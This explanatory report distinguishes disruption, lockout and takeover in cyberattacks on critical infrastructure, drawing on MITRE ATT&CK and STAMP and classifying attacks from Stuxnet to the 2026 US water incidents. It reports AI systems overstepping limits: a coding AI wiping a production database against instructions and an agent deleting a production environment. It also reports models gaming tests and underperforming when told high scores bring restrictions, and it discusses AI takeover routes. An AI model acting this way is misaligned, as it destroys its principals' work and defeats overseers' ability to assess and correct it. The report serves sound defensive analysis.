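# Defining loss of control over critical infrastructure: when a cyberattack counts as takeover

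## Two meanings of losing control

Critical infrastructure is the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, economy or public health. Computers run much of the machinery in these systems, so an intruder who gains access to the computers may be able to stop the machinery or operate it. As AI models have become better at breaking into computers, governments and AI developers have had to consider when an attack carried out with or by AI would count as a loss of control over infrastructure.

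Suppose a regional power grid fails after an attack in which an AI system took part. The attack is a takeover if the attacker commands the grid's switches, keeps operators from overriding those commands and withstands attempts at removal. It is severe disruption if the attacker has disabled enough equipment to make the supply fail but commands none of it. Households lose power in both cases. After severe disruption, engineers repair and restart the grid, but in a takeover they must first remove the attacker from a system that still carries out the attacker's commands.

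The AI system's part in the attack raises a separate question, because AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean something else.

### What the law counts as critical infrastructure

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the United States that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The European Union's Directive 2022/2557, on the resilience of critical entities, instead covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service (definition reproduced in *Critical infrastructure*, from the EU's railway agency, ERA). A single pumping station could therefore qualify under the EU definition even if losing it would not have the national effect that the American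 definition requires.

Neither definition depends on who controls the system. Nor does the directive's definition of an "incident", which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)829* gives as an event that disrupts an essential service or could significantly disrupt it. The definition is deliberately broad. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, the directive addresses all hazards, natural or man-made, accidental or intentional. An intruder who controls a substation undetected and a storm that brings down its power lines can both be incidents, so the legal category does not distinguish a takeover from a breakdown.

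### One control loop

Operational technology consists of the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment. Most of it is made up of control loops, such as the one that regulates the level of a town's water tank. A sensor measures the water level. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a target, for example four metres, and sends a command to run or stop the pump. An actuator, here the pump's motor, carries out the command. The level changes, the sensor takes a new reading and the cycle repeats.

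The operator mostly stays outside this cycle, watching the level on a screen and occasionally changing the target or stopping the pump. From the control room, the operator can monitor the tank only through the sensor and move its water only through the controller and pump. If those links fail, somebody can still drive to the site and work the pump by hand, which engineers call manual operation.

Safety engineers have long described accidents in terms of such loops. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the engineers' method to AI. In this method, a system is safe while its controller keeps it within set bounds, and when it leaves those bounds, control has been lost somewhere in the loop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) separates four ways this can happen. For the tank,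 the controller may receive a true reading and still give the wrong order. It may give the wrong order because the reading is false or late. It may give the right order, but the pump may not respond. Or the pump may run as ordered, but the tank may not fill because a main has burst.

All four leave the town short of water or the tank overflowing, but they differ in who, if anyone, controls the equipment. A burst main gives nobody control. False readings may come from a worn-out sensor, or from a person who supplies them on purpose and so steers the pump without giving it an order. The engineers' usage is too wide for judging attacks because it counts every departure from safe bounds. "Operators' loss of control" has a narrower sense, in which the people who run a plant can no longer command it, even after the interference has stopped. If the screen and the pump work normally again as soon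 as the intruder is disconnected, the operators have suffered only an interruption.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Enough disruption can therefore make people lose control without an AI or anyone else gaining it. The paper adds that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. If a water company loses its control room but fills its tanks by hand, it has lost control of its operational technology and still achieves its goal. The townspeople care mainly about the water supply, though an investigator would also want to know about the control room.

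### Losing the plant and losing the AI

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, regardless of what the system is connected to.

"Loss of control" has more than these two meanings. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, studied how other safety-critical industries use the phrase and found that its meaning varies even within a single industry. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot cannot command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a misplaced radioactive source. The researchers concluded that these usages offer little help with AI, because none had to account for a system that might itself cause the loss of control.

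Operators can lose control of a plant even when the attackers keep full control of the AI they use. For example, criminals could use an AI model to attack a water company and leave its staff unable to control the pumps, even though the model followed all the criminals' instructions and stopped when told to. The criminals could have achieved the same result with ordinary software.

People can also lose control of an AI without losing control of infrastructure. Stix and colleagues mention a small-scale case, with no plant involved, in which a coding AI wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing.

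A third case is closer to the border between disruption and takeover. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, was given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, and caused a 13-hour outage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists cloud platforms and energy grids among critical environments in its chapter on loss of control. If the account is right, an AI acted against its operators' wishes inside infrastructure and a service failed. But nothing in the account suggests that the agent kept the engineers from regaining control of the system, so it describes disruption. *Signals in the Noise* also says that no real-world loss of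 control has been confirmed.

In the catastrophic case, both losses of control occur together. Barrett and colleagues describe two routes to this outcome in the literature on existential risk. People may deploy highly capable AI in a power grid, a financial system or nuclear command and then lose control of it, or an AI may spread into such systems by itself. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK Parliament's upper chamber, makes the same distinction when it refers to an AI that "was given or gained" control over high-impact systems.

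The routes call for different safeguards. An AI that already issues switching commands in a grid does not need to break in, and for this case the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to the permissions and access that deployers grant. Skill at intrusion matters more for an AI that starts outside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) singles out models at the frontier of offensive cyber capability, giving Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the example, and calls for continuous monitoring of the risk that they could power agents that carry out cyber operations autonomously. It also cautions that the present evidence concerns component capabilities and does not show that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

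Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply that losing control of an AI leads to losing control of what people depend on, such as the food supply, without making clear how that would happen. For a power grid, the missing steps are fairly clear. People would have to be unable to stop the AI, and the grid's operators would have to be unable to work around it. If crews can disconnect the control system and run the substations by hand, they still control the grid even if no one can stop the AI. If the grid is damaged, shutting down the AI does not by itself return control to the operators.

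### Definitions of loss of control over AI

The definition of loss of control with the broadest expert backing has recently changed. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition replaces that last condition with "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

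Stix and colleagues had asked whether the old wording covered cases where recovery is possible but extremely difficult and expensive. The new wording does cover them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the revised definition and bases its classification of incidents on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The Singapore Consensus of 2026 keeps the older phrase, "no clear path", and its definition explicitly includes people passively ceding control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats passive loss as a separate matter and limits its chapter to AI systems that actively undermine control.

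The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the code's definition of loss of control as "risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". Losing any one of these abilities is enough under this definition, even if the loss is brief and recovery is inexpensive.

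RAND, the American policy research organisation, published a third definition in July 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The consequences are part of this definition, but they need not be permanent. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, similarly describes models departing so far from their authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. "Operator" here means the person running the AI, but in a power company it means the person running the grid, and readers who move between the two literatures can easily miss the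 difference.

A model that cheats on a test shows how far apart the definitions are. Suppose a user asks a model to write a program that passes a set of checks, and the model finds a loophole that makes the checks report success. Stix and colleagues argue that this arguably meets the Code's definition, because the user has lost the ability to direct the model reliably. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the user can simply stop the model and discard its work. Stix and colleagues were discussing the report's 2025 wording, but their argument still holds under the 2026 revision, because regaining control takes almost no effort. The 2026 edition also states explicitly that its loss-of-control scenarios differ from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems.

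The Code is narrower than that example suggests. Its definition of losing control appears in a list of systemic risks, which the Code says must have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. Its recitals add that, in cases of doubt, readers should interpret the list in light of the probability and severity of harm. One cheating model therefore fits the wording of the definition, but on any reasonable reading it is not the kind of event the list is meant to cover.

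An attack with an obedient AI creates the opposite difficulty, because a power grid can be completely taken over without any loss of control over AI. If a hostile state directs a model to seize a foreign grid and the model complies, the AI is under the state's control throughout, so the International AI Safety Report's phrase "outside of anyone's control" does not apply, however long the blackout lasts. On the natural reading, nobody has lost the ability to direct the model in the Code's sense either. The Code deals with such attacks separately under cyber offence, which covers large-scale attacks on critical systems and names critical infrastructure as an example.

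### Harm thresholds and capability thresholds

Under either meaning, someone has to decide how much loss calls for action. A harm threshold sets that level in deaths, injuries or money lost. Stix and colleagues report that the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment counted a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if it caused direct economic losses above $100 million. They use a higher figure from the same assessment to help mark off the milder of their three degrees of loss of control.

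A capability threshold is defined by what an AI model can do, whether or not harm has occurred. A developer might set one at the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, and check for it on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack skills. A model can cross this threshold in a laboratory without disrupting any real infrastructure. An attack can cross a harm threshold even if the attackers use no AI.

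Each kind of line has its own weakness as evidence. Losses can mostly be counted only after the event, and they accumulate in the same way whether an attacker controls the grid or has only broken it. An attacker who controls a grid without interrupting power may cause no loss large enough to count. Capability tests can give warning before an attack, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A high score also does not show that a model would attack anything, or that anyone has given it the access to do so.

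Incident-response rules have to turn such thresholds into duties. The Code of Practice does this by setting a two-day deadline for reporting serious incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But when Somani and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025, they found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response.

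## Describing who controls an industrial process

Security engineers can describe who commands a plant during an attack using terms from ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Counts of losses and scores for an AI model's skill do not record this. Demand for the catalogue grew after cyberattacks on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016, according to *MITRE ATT&CK® for Industrial Control Systems* (Alexander, Belisle and Steele, 2020). MITRE's older catalogue had terms for how intruders moved through office computers, but not for what they did next, such as operating circuit breakers in a substation.

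The catalogue groups attackers' actions ("techniques") by the goals they serve ("tactics"). One tactic, "Impact", covers harm to the plant and contains twelve techniques. Several concern lost revenue, stolen information or damaged property. Six describe effects on the operators' view of the process (what their screens show about it) or their control (their ability to change it).

### Denial, loss and manipulation

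MITRE's *Denial of View* (2020) describes a temporary failure of the operators' display, which recovers once the interference ends. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) describes a sustained or permanent failure, after which somebody has to go to the equipment to restart it or run it by hand. The process may be unaffected in either case. For example, a water company's pump can keep filling the tank to the right level while the operators' screen is blank.

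MITRE makes the same distinction for control. Its *Denial of Control* (2020) describes operators and engineers who temporarily cannot adjust a process, which may keep running, though not necessarily as they want. Its *Loss of Control* (2020) matches the narrow sense of operators' loss of control introduced earlier, in which operators still cannot command the process after the attacker stops interfering.

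MITRE sets no number of hours that separates temporary from sustained, so it is more useful to ask whether operators regain control once the interference stops. If an intruder blocks the link between a control room and a pump for two days, and the pump responds normally as soon as the link is free, the operators have experienced a denial of control. If the intruder instead erases the pump's controller in a minute and leaves, the operators have lost control, even if a technician fits a replacement the same afternoon. Unlike a denial, a loss requires the company to repair or replace something after the interference ends.

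Manipulation differs from both because the attacker substitutes something false or unwanted. In MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), the screens show a false state of the process, and operators who trust them may give commands that damage the plant. In MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020), the attacker changes the process itself, for example by altering a target value. How long the manipulation lasts depends on when operators detect it.

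Loss of safety concerns a separate set of equipment. Many plants have safety systems whose sole purpose, as MITRE puts it, is to make a process fail in a predetermined safe manner. They are needed because many dangerous conditions develop too quickly for a person to react. Alexander and colleagues note that failures in ordinary control systems are often noticed promptly, while a failure in a safety system can stay hidden because the system lies dormant until something goes wrong. An attacker who disables a safety system removes a limit on what the process can do, but does not gain control of the process by doing so. If operators discover the compromise, strict policies can require them to shut the plant down, in which case the operators order the shutdown even if the attacker wanted it.

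### What "loss of control" leaves out

MITRE's "loss of control" means that operators have lost control, whether or not the attacker has gained it. MITRE uses the label both for ransomware that forced a manufacturer into manual operation and for intruders who changed the passwords on water utilities' controllers. An attacker can cause a loss of control by destroying the control system so that nobody can use it.

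Manipulation of control is the category closest to an attacker commanding the process, but it does not require the operators to be shut out. They may be able to reverse each change as soon as they notice it. Even an attack labeled as both manipulation and loss of control is not necessarily a takeover, because the labels record effects that occurred at some point in the attack, perhaps on different pieces of equipment. MITRE lists the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid under denial, loss and manipulation of control, although crews restored much of the power by hand. A takeover requires the attacker to command a piece of equipment while the operators are shut out of it.

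A takeover could even fall outside MITRE's definition of loss of control. Suppose an intruder runs a plant for a month against its operators' efforts, and the controls respond to the operators normally within a minute of the intruder's removal. On the natural reading of MITRE's definitions, the month consists of denial and manipulation of control because the operators regained control once the interference ended, even though they would reasonably say that they had lost control of the plant.

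MITRE's catalogue lists other elements of a takeover separately, as goals that attackers pursue on the way to an impact. Blocking operators' intervention falls under the tactic "Inhibit Response Function", and keeping a foothold in the system falls under "Persistence". This arrangement suits defenders who want to recognise an attack in progress, but someone judging whether the outcome was a takeover has to consider these elements together.

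### What a controller needs

Safety engineers instead ask what a controller needs in order to have control. Their accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), underlies the control-loop method described earlier. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) draws on earlier work in cybernetics for four conditions. A controller, human or automatic, must have a goal, a model of the process, feedback about the state of the process, and a way to affect that state. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) give equivalent conditions in the language of control theory: a preference function, a system model, observability and controllability.

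Control fails when any one of these is missing. Suppose the water tank has a target of four metres and someone cuts the cable to its pump. The operator knows the tank needs water, but she has no working command path, so she cannot start the pump from the control room.

Feedback can fail while commands still seem to work. Leveson describes major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators commanded a valve to move and their instruments wrongly showed that it had. The indicator registered that power had reached the valve, but not the valve's position.

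An operator's faulty model of the process is harder to spot because the readings may be correct and the pump may be working. For example, she might watch the level fall while she waits for the pump to start automatically, unaware that a colleague has switched off its automatic mode. According to Leveson, accidents most often result from this kind of mismatch between what a controller believes the process is doing and what it is actually doing. She applies this especially to accidents caused by interactions between components, which can happen even when no component has broken.

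Finally, an intruder may change the controller's target. If the intruder resets it to one metre, the sensor, controller and pump will all work correctly, but they will hold the tank at the intruder's chosen level instead of the water company's.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns this model into a procedure. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that analysts first decide which losses to prevent and then draw the system as a set of control loops. Next, they look for commands that could lead to those losses and work out why a controller might give such a command, or why equipment might fail to follow a safe one. Leveson and Thomas say analysts can also use STPA for cybersecurity. Barrett and colleagues, however, excluded malicious people from their detailed analysis of AI.

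Judging an attack requires applying the four conditions separately to the operators and the attacker. An intruder can cut the operators' command path without gaining the ability to send commands. An intruder who can switch the pump but receives no readings can empty or overfill the tank, but cannot reliably hold it at a chosen level.

Leveson's diagram of a control loop also allows for a human supervisor who observes and acts on the process directly, without going through the computer, as in manual operation. In discussing shared control, she cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred where two activities overlapped, although such areas made up only a small part of the whole. Those incidents involved no attacker, but they suggest that when an intruder and an operator give a pump opposite orders, the conflict may be dangerous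 even if the operator eventually prevails.

### A three-part test of takeover

MITRE's and Leveson's terms can be combined into a working definition of takeover. An attack is a takeover if the attacker can issue commands that the process obeys, the operators cannot override those commands, even by operating the process manually, and the attacker withstands attempts at removal. This definition is the report's own, not a standard, and neither MITRE nor Leveson proposes it. It applies equally to human and AI attackers.

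The test gives wrong results if any part is dropped. Suppose criminals encrypt the computers that run a pumping station and reinfect each one that staff restore. The pumps have stopped, staff cannot restart them, and the criminals are hard to remove. Without the requirement that the process obey the attacker, this would count as a takeover, even though the criminals cannot run the pumps. It is a lockout, so the company need not fear that the criminals will use the pumps to overfill its tank.

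The requirement about overriding excludes intruders whose commands staff can quickly reverse. An intruder might stop a pump every night for a month and evade every attempt at removal, while the night operator restarts the pump within a minute each time. Without this requirement, the intruder would count as having taken over the station, even though it never stopped supplying water. Manual operation has to count because staff can also command a pump from outside the control room. If a switch at the station disconnects the pump from its controller, an intruder who has taken over the controller can no longer operate the pump.

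An override must come in time. Leveson stresses that every control loop has delays, and these vary greatly between processes. If a tank holds twelve hours of water, staff have time to drive to the station. But if a pressure surge can burst a main within seconds, a hand-operated valve two hours away is no help, and only an automatic safety device could intervene. This is why an attacker who has disabled the safety system is better placed to take over a fast process.

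To override an intruder, operators must be able to make the machinery do what they want, not only stop it. Staff can usually cut the power to a pump, which ends the intruder's command over it but also stops the pumping. If a town needs the water, the operators have not overridden the intruder until they can run the pump.

If the definition did not require that the intruder be hard to remove, every brief hijacking would count as a takeover. For example, an intruder might run a pump for ten minutes, overriding the control room's commands, until a technician unplugs a modem. That event would be classified the same way as an attack in which the intruder regains control each time engineers restore the controllers from clean backups.

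A brief seizure of a plant's controls is better described in MITRE's terms, as manipulation of control together with denial of control, than as a takeover. An aircraft seized for ten minutes has still been hijacked, but at the plant, once the technician has unplugged the modem, nobody has to be removed before repairs can begin. Ten minutes may be enough to wreck a plant, which is a good reason to measure damage separately. Under this test, some very destructive attacks may not count as takeovers. The test also leaves open how long an attacker has to hold out, which is a matter of degree.

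### When operators do not know

The test is hardest to apply when an intruder takes control secretly. Suppose an intruder runs the pumps and sends the control room false readings that show the station operating normally. The staff could regain control of the pumps at once with a working hand switch, but they do not use it because they do not know there is anything to override.

By Leveson's four conditions, the operators have lost control. They have no true feedback, so their model of the station is wrong, and someone else is running the pumps for their own goal. The operators' command path works, but they have no reason to use it. They would be in charge if they knew more, but it would be odd to say that they are in charge now. MITRE records no standard method for detecting manipulation of control, so this could go on for a long time.

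This is arguably not a takeover, because the switch works and one visit to the station could end the intruder's command. Leveson observes that people who worked beside their machines could hear, feel and see the process, and lost much of this information when they moved to distant control rooms. An engineer standing next to a silent pump would not be fooled by a screen that shows it running. For manipulated views, MITRE recommends checking the data through a separate communication channel, and a telephone call to the station may be enough.

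It seems best to give covert command a separate verdict and to judge the case again once the intruder is discovered. If the staff turn the switch and the pumps respond, the intruder commanded the station but never took it over as the test defines takeover. If the switch does nothing and the intruder survives attempts at removal, the attack is a takeover. Until someone tries to regain control, the evidence does not show whether the intruder could have resisted. A verdict of covert command does not measure how serious the attack is, since a hidden intruder may do more harm than a visible one.

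An intruder can also steer an automatic controller by feeding it false readings, without sending any commands. Leveson similarly regards software that only advises human operators as controlling the process indirectly. The test should therefore treat false readings as commands when the response to them is dependable. A human operator's response is less dependable, because the operator may doubt the screen and send someone to check.

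### A pumping station in six states

Suppose a pumping station fills a town's tank. Operators run the station from a distant control room, and staff can run the pumps by hand using switches on site. An intruder puts the station into six different states, with repairs in between.

In the first state, the screens go blank until the interference stops. In the second, the intruder damages the pump motors and leaves. In the third, the intruder changes the controller's password and sends no further commands, so the pumps continue on their old settings. In the fourth, the intruder starts and stops the pumps, and staff respond by switching to manual operation. In the fifth, the intruder runs the pumps and hides this from staff with false readings. In the sixth, the intruder runs them openly while the hand switches are out of service, and regains command each time engineers restore the controller.

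| State | Who sees the true state | Who commands the pumps | Can staff run it by hand? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blank screens | Anyone at the station | The operators' existing settings | Yes | Interruption (denial of view) |
| 2. Damaged motors | Operators | Nobody, as the pumps cannot respond | No, until repaired | Severe disruption |
| 3. Changed password | Anyone at the station | Nobody new; the old settings still apply | Yes | Lockout from the control system |
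| 4. Open interference | Operators and intruder | The intruder, until staff switch to manual | Yes | Contested command, not a takeover |
| 5. False readings | The intruder | The intruder | Yes, but they do not know they need to | Covert command, to be judged again on discovery |
| 6. No working override | Operators and intruder | The intruder | No | Takeover |

Whether the town has water is not a reliable basis for these judgments. The second state is the only one in which the taps are certain to run dry, provided repairs take longer than the tank lasts, and the intruder has gone by then. In the sixth state, the intruder may choose to keep the tank full, and households may notice nothing.

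In the fourth and sixth states, the intruder gives the pumps the same kinds of command. The verdicts differ because in the sixth state the hand switches don't work and the engineers try but fail to remove the intruder. Whether an attack becomes a takeover therefore depends on the plant and the condition of its equipment as well as the attacker's skill. A company that removes its hand switches to save on maintenance makes a takeover easier, even if its computers are no easier to break into. Taking over one station also gives the intruder control of only a small part of a country's water supply.

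Staff in the sixth state can still cut the power. This would stop the pumps and end the intruder's control over them, replacing the takeover with a disruption that the staff chose. Whether they should do this depends on how much water is left in the tank and what the intruder is doing with the pumps.

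## Judging recorded attacks: disruption, lockout or takeover

In the pumping station example, engineers repaired the station before each new state began. In a real attack, several of these states can follow one another within hours, and different equipment can be in different states at the same time. It is therefore best to judge each stage of an attack before judging the whole.

### Attacks in which the intruder gave commands

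On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public sources. At about 3:30 p.m., operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the circuit breakers at their substations. At about the same time, the intruders sent commands to a second company's network management system, and half an hour later the cursors began to move at the third. The intruders opened breakers at more than 50 substations across the three companies.

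At this stage the attackers met the first part of the takeover test, because the breakers responded to their commands. They nearly met the second part too, because the operators had little time to react and, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023), the attack shut them out of their equipment.

Within about an hour, however, the intruders had disabled the devices that carried the control rooms' commands to the breakers, which presumably ended their own remote command of the breakers as well. They also wiped computers and blocked one company's call centre for three hours. By then the attack was a lockout combined with a blackout.

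Engineers drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within six hours. More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations manually because they could not operate the breakers remotely, so the operators' loss of control lasted much longer than the blackout. The attack was not a takeover, because the attackers commanded the breakers for about an hour at most and then destroyed the route they were using. They no longer had control when the engineers reached the substations.

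*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official US account from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The investigators could not independently review the technical evidence. The interviewees said that several people outside the companies operated the breakers remotely. If so, no AI gave the commands that caused the blackout. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

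Stuxnet is the best-known case of covert command. This malicious program, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz for months at least, while showing the operators normal readings. By an often-repeated estimate, it damaged about a thousand centrifuges, although no household lost a service. Its makers had written its instructions in advance, so neither a person nor an AI had to direct it during the attack. Iran continued to enrich uranium after the discovery. On the public evidence, Stuxnet never became a takeover, because its control of the centrifuges depended on the operators not knowing about it.

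In January 2024, intruders reached a control screen in the small town of Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer, a newsletter writer, reports this citing the US Treasury and does not connect AI with the attack. The intruders belonged to the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which the security firm Mandiant has linked to Sandworm, the Russian unit that MITRE holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackout. They affected one tank for less than an hour, which is manipulation of control in MITRE's terms but much too brief for a takeover. It is also unclear whether they could have held the tank at a chosen level.

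### Lockouts

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals demand payment to restore them. In March 2019 a type called LockerGoga infected Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. According to MITRE, it reached some of the company's production systems and forced a switch to manual operation. Staff could still produce aluminium, though less efficiently, and full recovery took weeks. The ransomware made computers unusable but did not give the criminals a way to run the machinery, so this was a lockout. An aluminium company is not as essential as a water utility, but the same kind of ransomware could lock a utility's staff out of their control system.

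The attackers who targeted Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 made no ransom demand. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms. The farms kept generating electricity, but local grid operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely. CERT Polska judges that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid.

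This was a lockout of the grid companies. The farms kept running on their existing settings, but the attackers had wrecked the equipment anyone would have needed to change those settings remotely. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. This removed a safeguard but gave the attackers no control over the farms.

On the same day, the attackers tried to erase the computers of a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software stopped the erasure on more than 100 machines where it had already begun, and a second attempt that day also failed. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026) records that the attempts affected neither heat supply nor electricity generation. It also notes that some analysts attribute the attacks to Russia's security service, the FSB, and others to its military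 intelligence agency, the GRU.

There is some evidence of AI use in the Polish attacks, but it comes from a manufacturing company that the attackers also hit, not from the energy sites. CERT Polska concludes that a large language model probably wrote one function in the program that destroyed the company's files. The function's style differed from the rest of the program, and it contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would probably not write. It was also badly designed, because it overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but ran more slowly than a complete overwrite would have. MITRE ATT&CK makes a broader and more confident claim, that the attackers used a language model to generate a custom script. A model may have helped to write the program, but nothing in CERT Polska's analysis suggests that an AI directed the attack.

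*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, reports incidents at water utilities in at least seven US states from 27 July 2026. Intruders locked staff out by changing the passwords and network addresses of controllers that utilities had left reachable from the internet, so staff could no longer monitor or command the connected equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. Low pressure is a health concern because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

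Estimates of the scale differ. The University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) says that hackers disrupted controls in more than 30 Minnesota communities. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* says only that they tried to break into at least 30 systems in the state. Cyware, a security company, later counted affected utilities in at least 12 states between 26 July and 10 August.

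Most of what the agencies describe is lockout, because the intruders kept staff from using the controllers but didn't use them to run the pumps. Some sites may have had a more serious problem, since at least one organisation told the FBI that it had found altered controller programs at several sites. Cyware goes further and describes both obvious lockouts and quieter changes to control logic, with false values on operators' screens. It considers the quieter changes more dangerous. A utility that regains access to a controller without checking its program could therefore believe it had suffered only a lockout, now over, while the intruders' changes still control the equipment.

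It is unknown whether AI played any part in these lockouts, and the FBI and EPA do not mention it. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device with a key role in the water attacks. But Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* identifies the script's targets as Siemens controllers, whereas the FBI had observed the lockouts only on Rockwell Automation controllers. The script is therefore evidence that attackers are using AI to study industrial equipment, but not that AI helped to lock out the water utilities.

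### Shutdowns with no attacker in command

Operators sometimes stop a plant that they could have kept running. In February 2020, CISA's *Ransomware Impacting Pipeline Operations* described an attack on a natural gas compression facility, which keeps gas moving along a pipeline. The ransomware disabled devices that staff needed to see what was happening in the facility. They chose to shut it down, and because other compression stations depended on it, the whole pipeline stopped for about two days. Paganini's *US CISA warns of Ransomware attacks impacting pipeline operations* reports that the company recovered by installing replacement equipment and loading saved configurations. *Assessment of Ransomware Event at U.S. Pipeline Operator*, by the security company Dragos, identifies the attack as one that the US Coast Guard had already reported in 2019.

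CISA and Dragos disagree about whether the operators lost control. E&E News' *Cyberattack shut down gas pipeline for days* quotes CISA as saying that "at no point did the victim lose control of operations". Dragos says that the ransomware caused both loss of view and loss of control. They may be using the terms differently, since staff could have lost some control functions and still been able to stop the plant safely. Dragos also describes the shutdown as controlled. On either account, the attack was a disruption, because the attackers never commanded the gas flow and the operators decided when to stop it.

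Hammer describes the attack a year later on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, as the same kind of event. Attackers reached the company's business systems, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The size of a shutdown is therefore poor evidence of how much an intruder controlled, because a cautious company may stop an entire pipeline over an intruder who could not have operated any of its valves.

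This makes it hard to judge the attack on a small British generator in July 2026. According to Security Buzz, *The Telegraph* reported that hackers with suspected links to Iran had taken the plant offline for four days without affecting the wider power supply. A government source told the newspaper that the plant was too small for mandatory reporting rules to apply. Neither the government nor the National Cyber Security Centre has published a technical account, and it isn't publicly known whether the hackers or the staff shut down the generator, or whether the hackers used AI.

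The four-day outage does not settle how to classify the attack. *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown*, by the security company TrendAI, points out that staff may have kept the generator offline while they inspected their systems and made sure it was safe to restart. Because the plant was small, they may have been under little pressure to hurry. For now, the evidence supports classifying the attack only as disruption. A technical report could change that if it showed, for example, that the generator did not respond to its operators for four days while intruders ran it.

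The link to the American water attacks is also uncertain. A specialist at Nozomi Networks, a company that protects industrial systems, told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same attackers were responsible. Security Buzz says there is no public evidence of a connection.

### How the attacks ended

| Attack | Did the attacker command the process? | How long the effects lasted | AI use | Verdict |
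|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Yes, secretly | Months at least | None | Covert command |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Yes, for about an hour at most | Six hours without power, over two months without remote control | People operated the breakers | Brief command, then lockout |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | No | Weeks | None reported | Lockout |
| US gas operator, reported 2020 | No | About two days | None reported | Disruption, with a shutdown chosen by operators |
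| Muleshoe, 2024 | Yes, over one tank | 30 to 45 minutes | None reported | Brief manipulation |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | No, though it had enough access to interrupt generation | Until repair of the damaged equipment | Probable, but only at a manufacturer attacked the same day | Lockout |
| US water utilities, 2026 | Mostly no; possibly at sites with altered programs | Varied between utilities | Unknown | Lockout, with possible covert command |
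| British generator, 2026 | Unknown | Four days | Unknown | Disruption, pending a technical report |

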